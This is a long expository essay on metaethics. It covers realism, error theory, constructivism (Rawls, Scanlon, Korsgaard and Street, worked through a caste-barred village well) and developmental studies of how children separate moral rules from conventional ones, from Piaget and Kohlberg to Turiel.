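In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch also argues from how we settle conflicts. Two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one prefers tennis and the other the cinema. Neither should insist on getting his way just because the preference is his. They should look for an impartial solution, such as taking turns or tossing a coin. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts this with two people who find a stray dog. One wants to look after it until they find the owner, and the other wants to torture it. Tossing a coin here would be absurd, and the first person should stand firm.

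Enoch concludes that moral conflicts are not conflicts of mere preference. If they were, impartial solutions would be as appropriate for moral conflicts as they are for conflicts of preference. The argument can be extended to conventions. If two countries that drove on different sides of the road merged, they could reasonably toss a coin to choose a side. But if one allowed people to torture dogs and the other did not, a coin toss would be the wrong way to choose a rule.

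However, few philosophers think that moral judgments are mere preferences, and more careful opponents can reply that the principle of impartiality is itself part of our morality, and that it requires us to give weight to people's harmless wishes but not to a wish to torture. An expressivist could add that disapproving of cruelty includes being unwilling to compromise over it. If so, our refusal to toss a coin follows from the content of our moral attitudes, whether or not there are moral facts. People also sometimes settle moral disagreements by an impartial procedure, as when a legislature votes on assisted dying, although those who lose rarely think the vote has shown that they were wrong.

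### Moral fixed points

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau try to show that some moral truths could not have been otherwise, because they belong to the very idea of morality. They call these truths the moral fixed points. Their list of ten includes the following claims:

- It is wrong to kill other people for recreation.
- It is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure.
- It is wrong to torture others just because they have inconvenienced you.
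- There is some moral reason to help people in distress when this is very easy and costs very little.
- The interests of others sometimes matter more, morally, than our own.

The claims about what is wrong mean that there is always a reason not to do the act, though other reasons might outweigh it. They apply only to beings like us in a world like ours. If people came back to life a few minutes after being killed, killing them might not be wrong.

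Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that some moral claims are conceptual truths, meaning they are true because of the concepts they contain. They give four signs of such a truth. It is necessary if it is true at all. It helps to define its subject, so people who reject it may be talking about something else. People who understand it can know it just by understanding it, and they are baffled when somebody denies it. The claim that two sets with the same members are the same set has all four signs, and they think the claim that recreational killing is wrong does too.

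If they are right, a society could approve of recreational killing, but any morality it had would include an objection to it. Boghossian thinks instead that the concept of wrongness leaves open which acts are wrong. It is hard to decide between these views by thinking about the word. If we met people who blamed and resented those who refused to kill for sport, and never those who did it, some of us would say they had a horrifying morality, and others would say they had none.

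Evers and Streumer (2016) argue in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* that this theory wrongly implies that error theorists are conceptually deficient. It seems unlikely that philosophers who have spent years thinking about moral concepts fail to grasp them. An atheist can agree that the concept of God is the concept of a perfect being and still deny that such a being exists. Similarly, an error theorist could agree that recreational killing would be wrong if anything were, but deny that anything is wrong.

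Even if the fixed points are conceptual truths, we can ask why anyone should care about them. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau imagine someone who prefers "schmorality", a system of rules without the fixed points. They do not try to show that he has a reason to prefer morality, and they note that every kind of realist faces this question. A conventionalist might therefore accept that schmorality is not morality, but ask what binds people to morality instead, apart from their society having adopted it.

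### Mackie's two arguments

J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, agreed with realists that ordinary moral claims are meant to state objective truths. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued for two main reasons that they fail to do so.

Relativists use moral disagreement to argue that moral truth is relative, but Mackie used it to argue that there are no objective values. He thought that moral codes differ because ways of life differ. He suggested, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, and not the other way round. Scientists disagree because their evidence is incomplete, but Mackie doubted that societies with different marriage customs had drawn different conclusions from poor evidence about what marriage ought to be.

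Boyd replies that moral inquiry resembles the social sciences, not physics. Its subject is complicated, its experiments are messy, and people with power have an interest in the results. Two traditions might begin with different partial truths, suffer different distortions and end up too far apart to settle their disagreement by any method they currently share, even if the question has an answer. Enoch similarly suggests that interests may explain why the poor tend to believe in the welfare state and the rich in property rights. Boyd also believes that if people agreed on all non-moral matters, they would agree on nearly all ordinary moral questions. Brandt's fieldwork among the Hopi gives some reason to doubt this, but where people would still disagree, Boyd can say that a few questions have no definite answer, just as there may be no definite answer to whether a particular person is healthy.

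These replies explain how moral disagreement could persist if realism were true, but they do not show that realism explains it better than Mackie does. His explanation seems at least as good for disagreement over customs such as monogamy. The realist's appeal to bias is a strong explanation of disagreement over slavery, where one side profits from its belief.

Mackie's other argument is that objective values would be very strange. In his view, moral claims imply that some facts, by themselves, give anyone who knows them a reason to act, whatever that person wants. Nothing else we know of is like that. We would also need a special faculty to detect such facts, and some explanation of how an act's wrongness is connected with its natural features, such as causing pain.

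Naturalists deny that moral facts contain any such demand. Boyd accepts that a thinking being, even a human being, could understand perfectly well what was good and have no reason to pursue it. On this view, moral facts give ordinary people reasons because ordinary people care about human needs. This removes the mystery, but it also means that the contented employee of Murder, Incorporated may have no reason not to kill the bank manager. Foot reached much the same conclusion when she compared moral people to volunteers.

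Non-naturalists are more inclined to accept that moral facts are unusual and deny that this counts against them. We also think that people ought to believe what the evidence supports, whether they want to or not. If demands of that kind are too strange to exist, then nobody ought to believe Mackie's conclusion because of his arguments. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can add that if it is part of the concept of wrongness that it applies to torture for convenience, we need no further fact to connect cruelty with wrongness. This doesn't answer Mackie's question about motives, which they set aside.

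### Do moral facts explain anything?

In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Harman challenged realists to show that moral facts ever explain what we observe. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of the trail, and so of her thought, includes a proton. Now suppose you turn a corner and see some children pour petrol on a cat and set it on fire. You immediately judge that this is wrong. To explain your judgment, we need to mention the children, the cat and the moral outlook you grew up with, but apparently not any fact that burning cats is wrong, since you would have made the same judgment without one.

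Sturgeon answered in *Moral Explanations* (1985) by questioning whether you would have condemned the act if it had not been wrong. The act is wrong because the children are hurting the cat for no good reason, so if it had not been wrong, something else about it would have been different. Perhaps the cat would already have been dead and the children would have been burning its body to prevent disease, and then you would probably not have condemned them. So the act's wrongness does seem to affect what you think. Sturgeon also gave the example of slavery, which is ancient, although widespread moral opposition to it arose only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, chiefly in Britain, France and North America. Some historians have explained this by arguing that slavery in the British and French colonies and the United States was much worse than earlier kinds. The explanation is controversial,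 but if it is correct, a moral fact helped to change people's moral beliefs.

Harman's supporters can say that the cat's pain and the slaves' suffering fully explain what happens, and that calling them wrong or bad adds nothing. This is a good reply to non-naturalists, who think that wrongness is something beyond the suffering. It is less effective against Sturgeon, who thinks that wrongness consists in natural facts like these. We could equally say that the movements of atoms fully explain how a virus makes someone ill, but we don't conclude that there are no viruses. Whether Sturgeon's answer succeeds therefore depends on whether naturalism is true, which Harman's challenge was meant to test.

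The role of upbringing in the example does not, by itself, favour Harman. Upbringing presumably explains why crowds in early modern Paris, who watched cats burn for entertainment, were not appalled. But training matters in physics too, since a visitor without it would see only a streak in the cloud chamber. Boyd insists that all observation depends on background beliefs, and he says that observation plays the same part in moral reasoning as it does in science. On his view, we observe what people need and how they fare under various arrangements, partly through sympathy and by examining ourselves. If there is an important difference, it is in where the teaching comes from. Protons helped cause the theories that physicists teach their students, and realists need some comparable connection between moral facts and the morality that parents teach their children. Whether they can supply it is the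 central question about debunking arguments, which a later section discusses.

Enoch responds to Harman by denying that a belief is justified only if it helps to explain something. We believe in protons because we need them to explain the world. Enoch argues that we also need normative truths, meaning truths about what we have reason to do, in order to deliberate. Suppose a nurse is wondering whether to report a colleague who drinks at work. She is trying to find the right answer, not just picking one as she might pick one of two identical tins in a shop. Enoch thinks this makes sense only if she assumes that there is a right answer. She also can't simply give up deliberating, because asking whether to stop is itself deliberating. He concludes that we are as justified in believing in normative truths as in believing in protons.

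An obvious objection is that needing to believe something does not make it true. Enoch answers that the same goes for explanation. Nothing guarantees that our best explanations of the world are true, and we trust them because explaining things is another project we cannot reasonably abandon. This is hard for critics to answer, but perhaps not impossible, because scientific explanations lead to predictions that can fail, while deliberation has no similar check. The nurse also may not need *stance-independent* truths. She might be asking what follows from her own deepest commitments, as some constructivists believe, and that question can have a right answer she does not yet know. Enoch thinks this misdescribes her, since she is thinking about her patients and not about herself. Opponents have admired the argument without accepting it. Faraci (2012), in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*,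 quotes the cover endorsement by the philosopher Hartry Field, who ranked the book high among "texts arguing for an obviously false conclusion".

### How philosophers divide

In a 2020 survey of philosophers around the world, 62% of the 1,719 who answered a general question about metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% favoured anti-realism (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*). The organizers, Bourget and Chalmers, invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 of them, or 23%, completed the survey (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). A more detailed question, which 1,024 people answered, offered five positions, and respondents could choose more than one.

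| Position | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% |
| Error theory | 5.3% |

The two realist positions add up to 58%, slightly less than the 62% who favoured realism on the general question. The difference may only reflect who answered each question, or some constructivists may also call themselves realists in the looser sense of the word. Neither question listed relativism or conventionalism, so the survey doesn't show how many philosophers hold those views.

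The figures also do not show that realism is true. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that they do, since it is not clear that philosophers tend to converge on the truth. They drew their questions mainly from English-language philosophy, and about 80% of the respondents belonged to its analytic tradition, so many of them had similar teachers and read the same books. Philosophers also seldom treat each other's opinions as evidence the way chemists rely on each other's results. In an abstract in LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), Lewis Ross calls them "notoriously sceptical" about deferring to one another. The survey does show, however, that experts have not dismissed objective moral truth.

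## Can people make morality without its being mere convention?

Constructivism, which about a fifth of the philosophers in that survey favoured, lies between realism and conventionalism. It holds that right and wrong depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions, rather than on what they actually accept.

Imagine a village with one good well. By custom, one caste may not use it, and its families walk an hour to a muddy stream instead. The other villagers believe that their touch would pollute the water. Nearly everyone accepts the rule, including most of the barred families, who have learned from childhood that they owe their caste to misdeeds in earlier lives. Such rules have existed. In 1927 the Indian jurist B. R. Ambedkar led a large crowd of "Untouchables" to drink from a public tank in the town of Mahad that higher castes had kept them from using.

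A strict conventionalist has to say that a woman barred from drawing water does wrong if she draws it at night, because the village has adopted and enforces the rule. A realist can say that the rule itself is wrong, whatever anyone would agree to. Most constructivists also condemn the rule, but they think it is wrong *because* people who chose or reasoned properly would not accept it.

So the procedure has to settle the answer, not just help us find it. A jury trying to find out whether the accused did it can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man. A lottery has no rightful winner before the draw, so a fair draw cannot pick the wrong one. Constructivists think moral reasoning is like the lottery in this respect, though it isn't random.

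### Choosing without knowing your caste

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that the principles rational people would choose for their society in a "hypothetical situation of equal liberty" determine what is just. These people choose behind a "veil of ignorance", which means they do not know their caste, their talents or what they care about most, so nobody can favour a principle because it suits him. Rawls excluded this knowledge because he thought such facts "arbitrary from a moral point of view" (quoted in *Rawls on Libertarianism*), as nobody has done anything to deserve, for example, being born into one family and not another.

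Whether people behind the veil would reject the caste rule can depend on how many villagers it bars from the well. Suppose that using the well is worth 10 to each villager and using the stream is worth 0. Under the rule, the well is worth 11 to those who may use it, because the queue is shorter. If the rule bars one villager in ten, someone equally likely to be anybody can expect 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 with the rule and 10 without it, so she would vote against it. If it bars only one in twenty, she can expect 0.95 × 11 = 10.45 with the rule, so she would vote for it.

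The economist John Harsanyi thought that people behind the veil should reason in roughly this way. Rawls disagreed because people behind the veil have no basis for estimating their chances and must live with the result for the rest of their lives. He thought they would secure equal basic liberties for everyone, open all positions to fair competition, and allow inequalities of wealth only if these benefit the worst off. The caste rule violates these principles even if it bars only a few people. But the disagreement shows that the result depends on how we describe the people who choose.

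Rawls meant his procedure to settle only questions of justice, such as how a society should distribute rights and wealth, and not questions such as whether you may lie to a friend. In 1980 he wrote that apart from the procedure "there are no moral facts", which sounds like a theory about all of morality, but he later presented his view as a practical doctrine on which citizens with different philosophies could agree. If each side in a political dispute claims to see the moral truth, it can only accuse the other of failing to see it. Rawls also did not want justice to depend on a constructivist account of all morality, because he expected reasonable people to disagree about such an account as much as about anything else in philosophy.

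### What no one could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) covers the part of morality that concerns how people treat one another. He imagines people who are well informed, under no pressure, and looking for principles that all of them can live by. An act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that no one in this position could reasonably reject.

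Scanlon does not need a veil, because everyone may object to a principle on their own behalf. The barred woman can object that she loses hours every day and that the stream makes her children ill. Her neighbours' only objection to sharing the well is that they would have to queue. Her complaint is much stronger than any of theirs, so she can reasonably reject a principle that permits the rule, and they cannot reasonably reject one that forbids it. Scanlon compares individuals' complaints one by one, so the neighbours' complaints do not add up to outweigh hers, whether the barred caste is a tenth of the village or a twentieth.

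The neighbours would presumably say they fear pollution, not queues. If people's touch did spoil the water, as it might in a cholera epidemic, a principle that kept some of them away could pass the test. But the belief that a person's caste can make their touch polluting is false, and the test assumes that people are informed. For the same reason, it does not matter that most of the barred families accept the rule. Harman based morality on the intentions people actually have, whereas Scanlon asks what they could reasonably reject, even if they have never thought of rejecting it.

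Scanlon's account depends heavily on the word "reasonably", and he does not try to construct what it refers to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that we cannot reason about what to do without starting from some judgments about reasons, so not all truths about reasons can result from a procedure. He is therefore a constructivist about wrongness who believes that some truths about reasons are not constructed.

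Critics object that this makes the procedure redundant, since we could say that the rule is wrong because it harms and humiliates people. Scanlon's defenders can answer that the harm explains why the woman could reasonably reject the rule, and that the fact that she could reject it explains what the rule has in common with quite different wrongs, such as breaking a promise. It also explains why most of us care whether we do wrong, since we want to be able to justify our conduct to the people it affects.

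### What every agent must value

Christine Korsgaard's theory is more ambitious. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tried to derive morality from what it takes to act for a reason at all. She thinks that realists merely assume that there are moral facts and never explain their authority. Even if it is a fact that the caste rule is wrong, a landowner can ask why this fact should bind him. Her answer starts from the person who asks. It goes roughly as follows:

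1. People can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons.
2. They find reasons in their "practical identities", the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as parent, artist or citizen.
3. Nobody has to keep any particular identity, but everyone needs some, because a reflective being cannot act without reasons. This need comes from our "humanity", by which Korsgaard means our capacity to reflect and choose our ends.
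4. So anyone who gets reasons from an identity must value the humanity that makes it a source of reasons.
5. Other people have the same humanity, so he must value it in them too.

The landowner thinks that his caste gives him a reason to guard the well. On Korsgaard's view, it gives him one only because he, as a human being, has taken it to matter. The barred woman has the same capacity to decide what matters, so he is inconsistent if he values it in himself and treats it as worthless in her. The argument applies to everyone who acts for reasons, including people who want nothing to do with morality. Harman placed the contented employee of Murder, Incorporated outside the moral agreement, but Korsgaard would say that the employee is already committed to valuing his victims.

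Critics object to the fourth step because something can be a condition of value without being valuable itself. Vaccines would be worthless if there were no diseases, but that does not make diseases valuable. Similarly, perhaps nothing would matter to the landowner if he could not reflect and choose, but it might not follow that his capacity to do so is valuable. Korsgaard replies that we need not trace value back from one condition to another if some principles are built into acting for reasons. This idea has also been criticized.

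The fifth step is also open to doubt. The landowner might say that he values his own humanity because it is his, and that he understands if the woman values hers. Korsgaard answers that reasons are by nature public, like the meanings of words. When the woman asks how he would like to be treated this way, he hears her objection as a reason and not as mere noise. An egoist could reply that he understands her reason but doesn't share it.

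### Reasons from where you stand

Sharon Street, who also uses the evolutionary origins of our values to argue against realism, agrees with Korsgaard that all reasons depend on the people who have them. But she denies that reflection leads everyone to the same morality. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition, on which something is a reason for a person if the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" the person's other judgments about reasons.

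*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a Harvard seminar handout, explains how this works. Suppose a woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately and knows that flying is the only way. Street thinks the woman cannot, with this clearly in mind, also judge that she has no reason at all to get on a plane. Her aim gives her a reason to fly, even if she does not know that flying is the only way.

People can therefore be wrong about their reasons. In the handout's example, Beth judges that she should eat the bowl of chili in front of her and also that she should live a long life. She has a fatal peanut allergy and doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts. Her two judgments conflict, and Street resolves the conflict in favour of the one that is more deeply hers, meaning the one she holds more strongly and that is more central to her values. Presumably Beth cares more about her life, so she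 shouldn't eat the chili.

The landowner may be mistaken in the same way. If he guards the well only to keep the water clean, he has no reason to keep the woman out, since her touch does not pollute it. But suppose that caste hierarchy is one of his deepest values, that he would still value it if he knew all the facts, and that it conflicts with nothing else he values. Then Street has to say that he has a reason to keep the woman out, that she has a reason to draw the water, and that there is no truth independent of both standpoints about which of them is right.

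This is a kind of relativism, but one that ties morality to each person's deepest values rather than to society's. The village's approval does not by itself count in the rule's favour. If a villager's own deepest values condemn the rule, she is right to reject it even if all her neighbours disagree.

The table compares what conventionalists and the four constructivists would say about the rule, and how much of morality each view covers.

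| View | What settles the matter | The caste rule | What the view covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict conventionalism | Whether the village has adopted the rule | Binding while in force | All moral requirements |
| Rawls | Whether people would choose it without knowing their caste | Unjust | Principles of justice |
| Scanlon | Whether anyone could reasonably reject it | Wrong | Right and wrong between people |
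| Korsgaard | Whether it is consistent with valuing humanity | Wrong | All reasons, and so all of morality |
| Street | Whether it fits a person's other values | Depends on the person | All reasons, and so all of morality |

### Is the procedure already moral?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. If the gods' love makes things pious, the gods could have made anything pious by loving it. If they love things for being pious, their love is not what makes those things pious. Russ Shafer-Landau raised a similar dilemma for constructivists in 2003. If their procedure has moral conditions built into it, it presupposes some morality that nobody constructed. If it has none, it seems able to approve anything, including the caste rule.

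Rawls's veil has moral conditions built into it, since it hides people's caste on the ground that caste is morally arbitrary. The villagers deny that caste is arbitrary, because they think people earn it in earlier lives. They might propose a different procedure, in which wise elders who know about everybody's past lives choose the rules, and the elders would probably keep the existing ones. The philosopher Mark Timmons argues that constructivists have no neutral way to choose between competing procedures.

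In this case Rawls could say that the villagers' procedure rests on a factual mistake about past lives. But an aristocrat with no theory of reincarnation may still believe that noble birth deserves deference, and pointing out facts may not change his mind.

Rawls and Scanlon can admit that they presuppose something moral, because neither tries to build all of morality from nothing. Many people are more confident that citizens are free and equal than they are about how a society should distribute wealth, so an argument from the first to the second is useful to them. But this leaves open what makes it true that citizens are equal. A realist could answer that question and accept the rest of Rawls's theory, so constructivism about justice alone is not really a rival to realism.

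Korsgaard has to answer differently, since she means to explain all of morality. She claims that her procedure contains only what anyone must accept to act for reasons, and that this is enough to rule out the caste rule. O'Neill gives a more modest version of this answer, arguing that when people depend on one another and neither instinct nor providence coordinates them, they can reason together only on principles that all of them could adopt. A principle of coercing or deceiving others fails this test, because the victims cannot act on it too. O'Neill admits that her defence of reason is circular, but thinks that any defence must be, because reason's standards would not be fundamental if their defence relied on some other standard.

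The caste rule fails her test if the villagers enforce it with threats. It is less clear whether it fails when families stay away from the well willingly because they believe what their parents told them. We could say that they were deceived, but their parents believed it too.

Street accepts that her procedure could approve almost anything, given suitable values to start with. But she denies that it has any moral content, because it relies only on what it is to value something. *Applications in Metaethics* disputes this. Suppose the landowner judges that his servant must get to Rome, and flying is the only way. The landowner's judgments commit him to thinking that the servant has a reason to fly, but they do not give the servant one. If my judgments about your reasons do not create reasons for you, we need to explain why my judgments about my own reasons create reasons for me. One natural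 explanation is that people have a special authority over their own lives, but this is a claim about what people have reason to do. If Street needs this claim, she presupposes something too, although much less than Rawls does.

### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard explains her idea of a built-in standard by comparing acting to building a house. A house is for sheltering people, so a builder whose house lets in the rain is building badly by a standard that comes with trying to build a house at all, not just showing a different taste in houses. Similarly, she thinks that anyone who acts is trying to govern himself by principles that could hold for everyone, and that the landowner does this badly.

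Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asked why anyone should care about such a standard. *New Shmagency Worries* explains his point by comparing chess with "shmess", a game like chess but with slightly different rules or aims. If you tell someone that chess players must try to checkmate their opponent, he can answer that he is playing shmess, and you then need a further reason why he should play chess instead. The landowner could likewise say that if agents have to share their wells, he will be a "shmagent", who deliberates and plans as agents do but lacks that commitment.

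The usual reply is that we can give up chess but not agency. Even asking whether to be an agent means looking for reasons, which is what agents do. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game does not give us a reason to play it well. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess every day may not care whether he wins. J. David Velleman and others respond that questions about reasons arise only for agents, so no one can ask Enoch's question from outside agency. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Fatherhood may work like this, because a man who had no good reason to become a father still has reasons to look after his children.

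These replies may well show that agents cannot escape the standards of agency, but they help Korsgaard only if those standards include morality. The landowner weighs his options, makes plans and sticks to them, which seems to be enough to make him an agent. If we define agency so that he counts, it is very hard to escape but seems to require little more than consistency. If the definition also requires respect for everyone's humanity, the landowner can ask why he should want to be an agent.

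Building morality into agency also makes it hard to explain how people do wrong. If the landowner acts only when he follows the moral law, he is not acting when he turns the woman away, and it is unclear why we should blame him. Korsgaard replies that people can follow the principles of action badly. Just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house, the landowner is still acting, because he is trying to govern himself by a principle.

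### Caligula

Philosophers use an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula to test how much consistency can rule out. Allan Gibbard introduced the example, and in Street's version Caligula "aims solely to maximize the suffering of others". He knows all the relevant facts, and none of his values conflict. Korsgaard thinks even he must be making a mistake by his own standards, though he may never discover it. Street thinks he need not be making any mistake, and that he would have good reason to torture people.

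Many philosophers consider this a serious problem for Street's theory. She finds it less alarming, partly because real people are not like Caligula. Moral commitments play a large part in most human lives, and she compares them to love. A mother might have had a different child and loved that one instead, but this does not weaken her reasons to care for the child she has. Michael Bratman replies that love's power to move us is not the same as its authority over us. An addict also feels a powerful urge, but we can still ask whether he should act on it.

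Under Street's theory, we can still oppose Caligula, because our own values give us reasons to protect his victims whether or not he agrees. But we can no longer claim that he is overlooking a reason to stop.

The landowner is a more troubling case than Caligula because he is ordinary. Many real people have sincerely valued caste and been otherwise kind and sensible. We can hope that such people would change their minds if they knew enough, and many probably would. But on Street's theory, whether the caste rule is wrong for a particular landowner depends on whether he would change his mind.

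James Lenman, who combines constructivism with expressivism, tries to rule out such cases by making moral reasoning something people do together. On his view, Caligula need not be inconsistent, but a community in which he does as he likes has failed politically. We could criticize the village in the same way, because the barred families have no real say in its rules. This seems to describe what is wrong there better than any inconsistency in the landowner's mind does. But the criticism works only if the families should have a say. That is a moral condition on the procedure, and constructivists must explain such conditions to answer the Euthyphro dilemma.

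In work published in 2016, Street looked for a less relativist view. She suggested that every agent faces the problem of becoming attached to things and people they will lose. Drawing on Buddhism, she proposed that we might solve it by identifying with awareness itself rather than with any one person's life, and that this would lead to compassion for everyone. If this were the best solution for every agent, even Caligula would have a reason to adopt it. Critics reply that such an impersonal standpoint may alienate people from their own lives, which were supposed to be the source of their reasons.

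## Do young children treat moral rules as conventions?

Strict conventionalists say an act is wrong only because a society has a rule against it. Realists and most constructivists disagree, and many adults seem to side with them when an act is plainly cruel. But adults may have learned to think this way. Small children hear "don't hit" and "don't eat with your fingers" from the same parents, often in the same tone of voice, and might at first treat both as things grown-ups forbid. Piaget and Kohlberg, the two most influential psychologists of moral development in the twentieth century, thought they do.

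### The rules of marbles

For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget asked boys to teach him marbles, then asked them where the rules came from and whether they could change them. Children of about six said that the rules came from their fathers or from God, and that a new rule would not be a proper rule. By about ten, they said that players could adopt any rule they all accepted. Piaget also told children about a boy who opens a door and breaks fifteen cups that he could not have known were behind it, and another who breaks one cup while trying to steal jam. Younger children often thought the first boy naughtier, because he had broken more.

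Piaget concluded that young children have a "heteronomous" morality, made up of other people's commands. As Vaish and Tomasello explain in *The Early Ontogeny of Human Cooperation and Morality*, he thought that children make moral judgments only out of respect for authority until they are eight or nine. He believed they outgrow this mainly by playing and arguing with other children, whom they do not have to obey.

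In one respect, Piaget's young children were the opposite of conventionalists. People who understand a convention know that a different rule would have worked as well, but the six-year-olds denied this even about the rules of marbles. If Piaget was right, though, they shared the conventionalist's belief that acts are wrong because rules forbid them. A child who believed this would see nothing wrong with hitting if adults allowed it.

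### Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg, an American, extended Piaget's work to adolescents and adults. In his best-known story, Heinz's wife is dying of cancer. A druggist sells a drug that might save her, but charges ten times what it costs to make, and Heinz cannot raise the money. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should steal the drug. He was more interested in their reasons than in their answers, and sorted the reasons into six stages. The examples in the table are simplified.

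| Stage | What makes an act right or wrong | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punishment and obedience | Heinz would go to prison |
| 2 | Self-interest and fair exchange | His wife would do the same for him |
| 3 | The approval of people close to us | A good husband would not let her die |
| 4 | Law and social order | Society would collapse if people stole whenever they had a reason |
| 5 | Rights and a social contract | People accept property laws to protect their lives, not to lose them |
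| 6 | Universal principles | Anyone who might turn out to be the wife would put life first |

Kohlberg called stages 3 and 4 "conventional", meaning that people at these stages try to meet the expectations of their family or society. He placed young children well below these stages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that children between about two and a half and six understand wrong behaviour as little more than what people typically punish.

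In his 1971 essay *From Is to Ought*, Kohlberg used this sequence to argue against relativism. In the subtitle, he promised to show how to commit the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of deriving moral conclusions from facts alone, "and get away with it". He reported that young people in the United States, Taiwan, Mexico and Turkey passed through the same stages in the same order, though at different speeds. If so, societies whose moralities seem quite different may share the same basic ways of reasoning.

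Kohlberg also argued that later stages are better because each can settle conflicts that the one before it cannot. A person at stage 3 who wants to be both a good husband and a good friend has no way to choose if the druggist is his friend. Stage 4 gives him laws that apply to everybody, but he needs stage 5 to judge whether a law is unjust. In Kohlberg's view, people move on when they notice such failures, which also give them a good reason to do so. He therefore thought that a psychologist explaining why people change and a philosopher asking whether they should would mention many of the same things. He did not claim that the facts alone prove any moral principle.

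The argument depends mostly on its second part, because a universal sequence is not necessarily an improvement. People all over the world, for example, become worse at focusing on nearby objects as they reach middle age. A relativist can accept that people tend to become more impartial and still ask why impartiality is the right standard for comparing the stages.

Later reviews confirmed some of Kohlberg's factual claims, but not the one he most needed, that moral growth naturally continues to stages 5 and 6. John Snarey's 1985 review of 45 studies from 27 countries found that people rarely skipped a stage or moved backwards, and that stages 1 to 4 appeared in a wide range of societies. Some people in nearly all the urban or middle-class groups reasoned at or close to stage 5, but nobody in the traditional village societies did. Stage 6 was so rare that Kohlberg and his colleagues had stopped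 scoring it. In 2007 John Gibbs, Snarey and two others reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries that used a simpler questionnaire, about why it matters to keep promises, save lives and so on. They also found similar development across cultures, but the questionnaire did not test for stages 5 and 6. Gibbs thought those stages described philosophical reflection, not a natural continuation of ordinary moral growth.

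Kohlberg's defenders can explain the gap by saying that people develop principles about laws and constitutions only when they have to deal with such institutions. His critics say he made a particular Western philosophy the goal of human development. Carolyn Edwards, who worked in Kenya, argued that stage 3 may suit a village where people settle disputes face to face, while stage 4 suits a state with courts and legislation. If she is right, a village elder who reasons at stage 3 lacks nothing he needs. Snarey also found moral arguments that Kohlberg's scoring manual did not recognize, such as appeals to communal equality on Israeli kibbutzim.

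The evidence for a universal sequence is strongest for the first four stages. At stage 4, people roughly equate what is right with what their society's laws and institutions require, and a relativist can accept that people everywhere come to think this way.

### Would it be all right if there were no rule?

Some of the difficulties emerged in the long-term studies by Kohlberg's own group, which began to show anomalies in the early 1970s, according to MoralEdK12's *Social Domain Theory*, by the psychologist Larry Nucci. For example, some young men who had reasoned at stage 4 in high school seemed to fall back to stage 2 in college, often while saying that morality was relative. Kohlberg's followers adjusted their descriptions of the stages, but his student Elliot Turiel decided that the theory had a deeper fault, because it assumed that young children have only one idea of a rule.

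Turiel needed a way to find out whether a child regarded a rule as moral or conventional without relying on the child to know these words. He borrowed two ideas from philosophers. The first was that moral requirements apply to everyone in similar circumstances, so an act that is morally wrong here should also be wrong in other places and at other times. The second was that nobody can cancel a moral requirement by giving permission. *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem* (Stich, 2024) describes the interview Turiel built on these ideas. The researcher tells a short story, for example about a child who pushes another off a swing because he wants to use it, or a child who wears pyjamas to school. The table gives questions like those researchers ask and the answers they typically get.

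| Question | Pushing a child off a swing | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it OK to do that? | No | No |
| Would it be OK at a school in a distant town? | No | Yes |
| Would it have been OK when your grandparents were children? | No | Yes |
| Would it be OK if your teacher said there was no rule against it? | No | Yes |
| Why is it wrong? | The other child gets hurt | The school does not allow it |

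Researchers classify a child's judgment as moral if she says that an act is wrong, that it would be wrong elsewhere and at other times, and that it would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it. They classify the judgment as conventional if she says that the act is wrong only here and only while the rule is in force. They look at her reasons separately. Turiel expected children to justify moral judgments by mentioning harm, justice or rights, and conventional ones by mentioning custom, authority, punishment or the need for order.

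The classification does not depend on how serious the child thinks the act is or whether she would punish it. Stich notes that participants in some of the research judged wearing pyjamas to school a more serious offence than stealing a pencil, although Turiel considered the theft moral and the pyjamas conventional.

Nucci describes an interview with a four-year-old girl at her preschool. She had just seen a boy hit someone too hard while they were playing. She knew there was a rule against hitting hard, but said that hitting hard would not be all right even without the rule, "Because he could get hurt and start to cry." She had also seen some children being noisy, which was against the rules too, but she said that noise would be all right if there were no rule against it, "Because there is no rule."

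In a 1978 study by Nucci and Turiel, observers in ten preschools recorded what happened when a child did something wrong. Interviewers then asked children who had seen it whether the act would be all right if there were no rule against it. Both teachers and children reacted when someone hit another child or took a toy, but it was mostly teachers who reacted when someone broke a rule about, say, where to sit. In most cases, the children's answers matched the researchers' own classification of the act as moral or conventional.

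In a study published in 1981, Judith Smetana showed pictures of ten misdeeds, some moral and some conventional, to 44 children between about two and a half and nearly five. She asked how bad each misdeed was, how much punishment it deserved, and whether it would be wrong without a rule or in another place. The children judged the moral misdeeds more serious and more deserving of punishment, and thought their wrongness depended less on rules.

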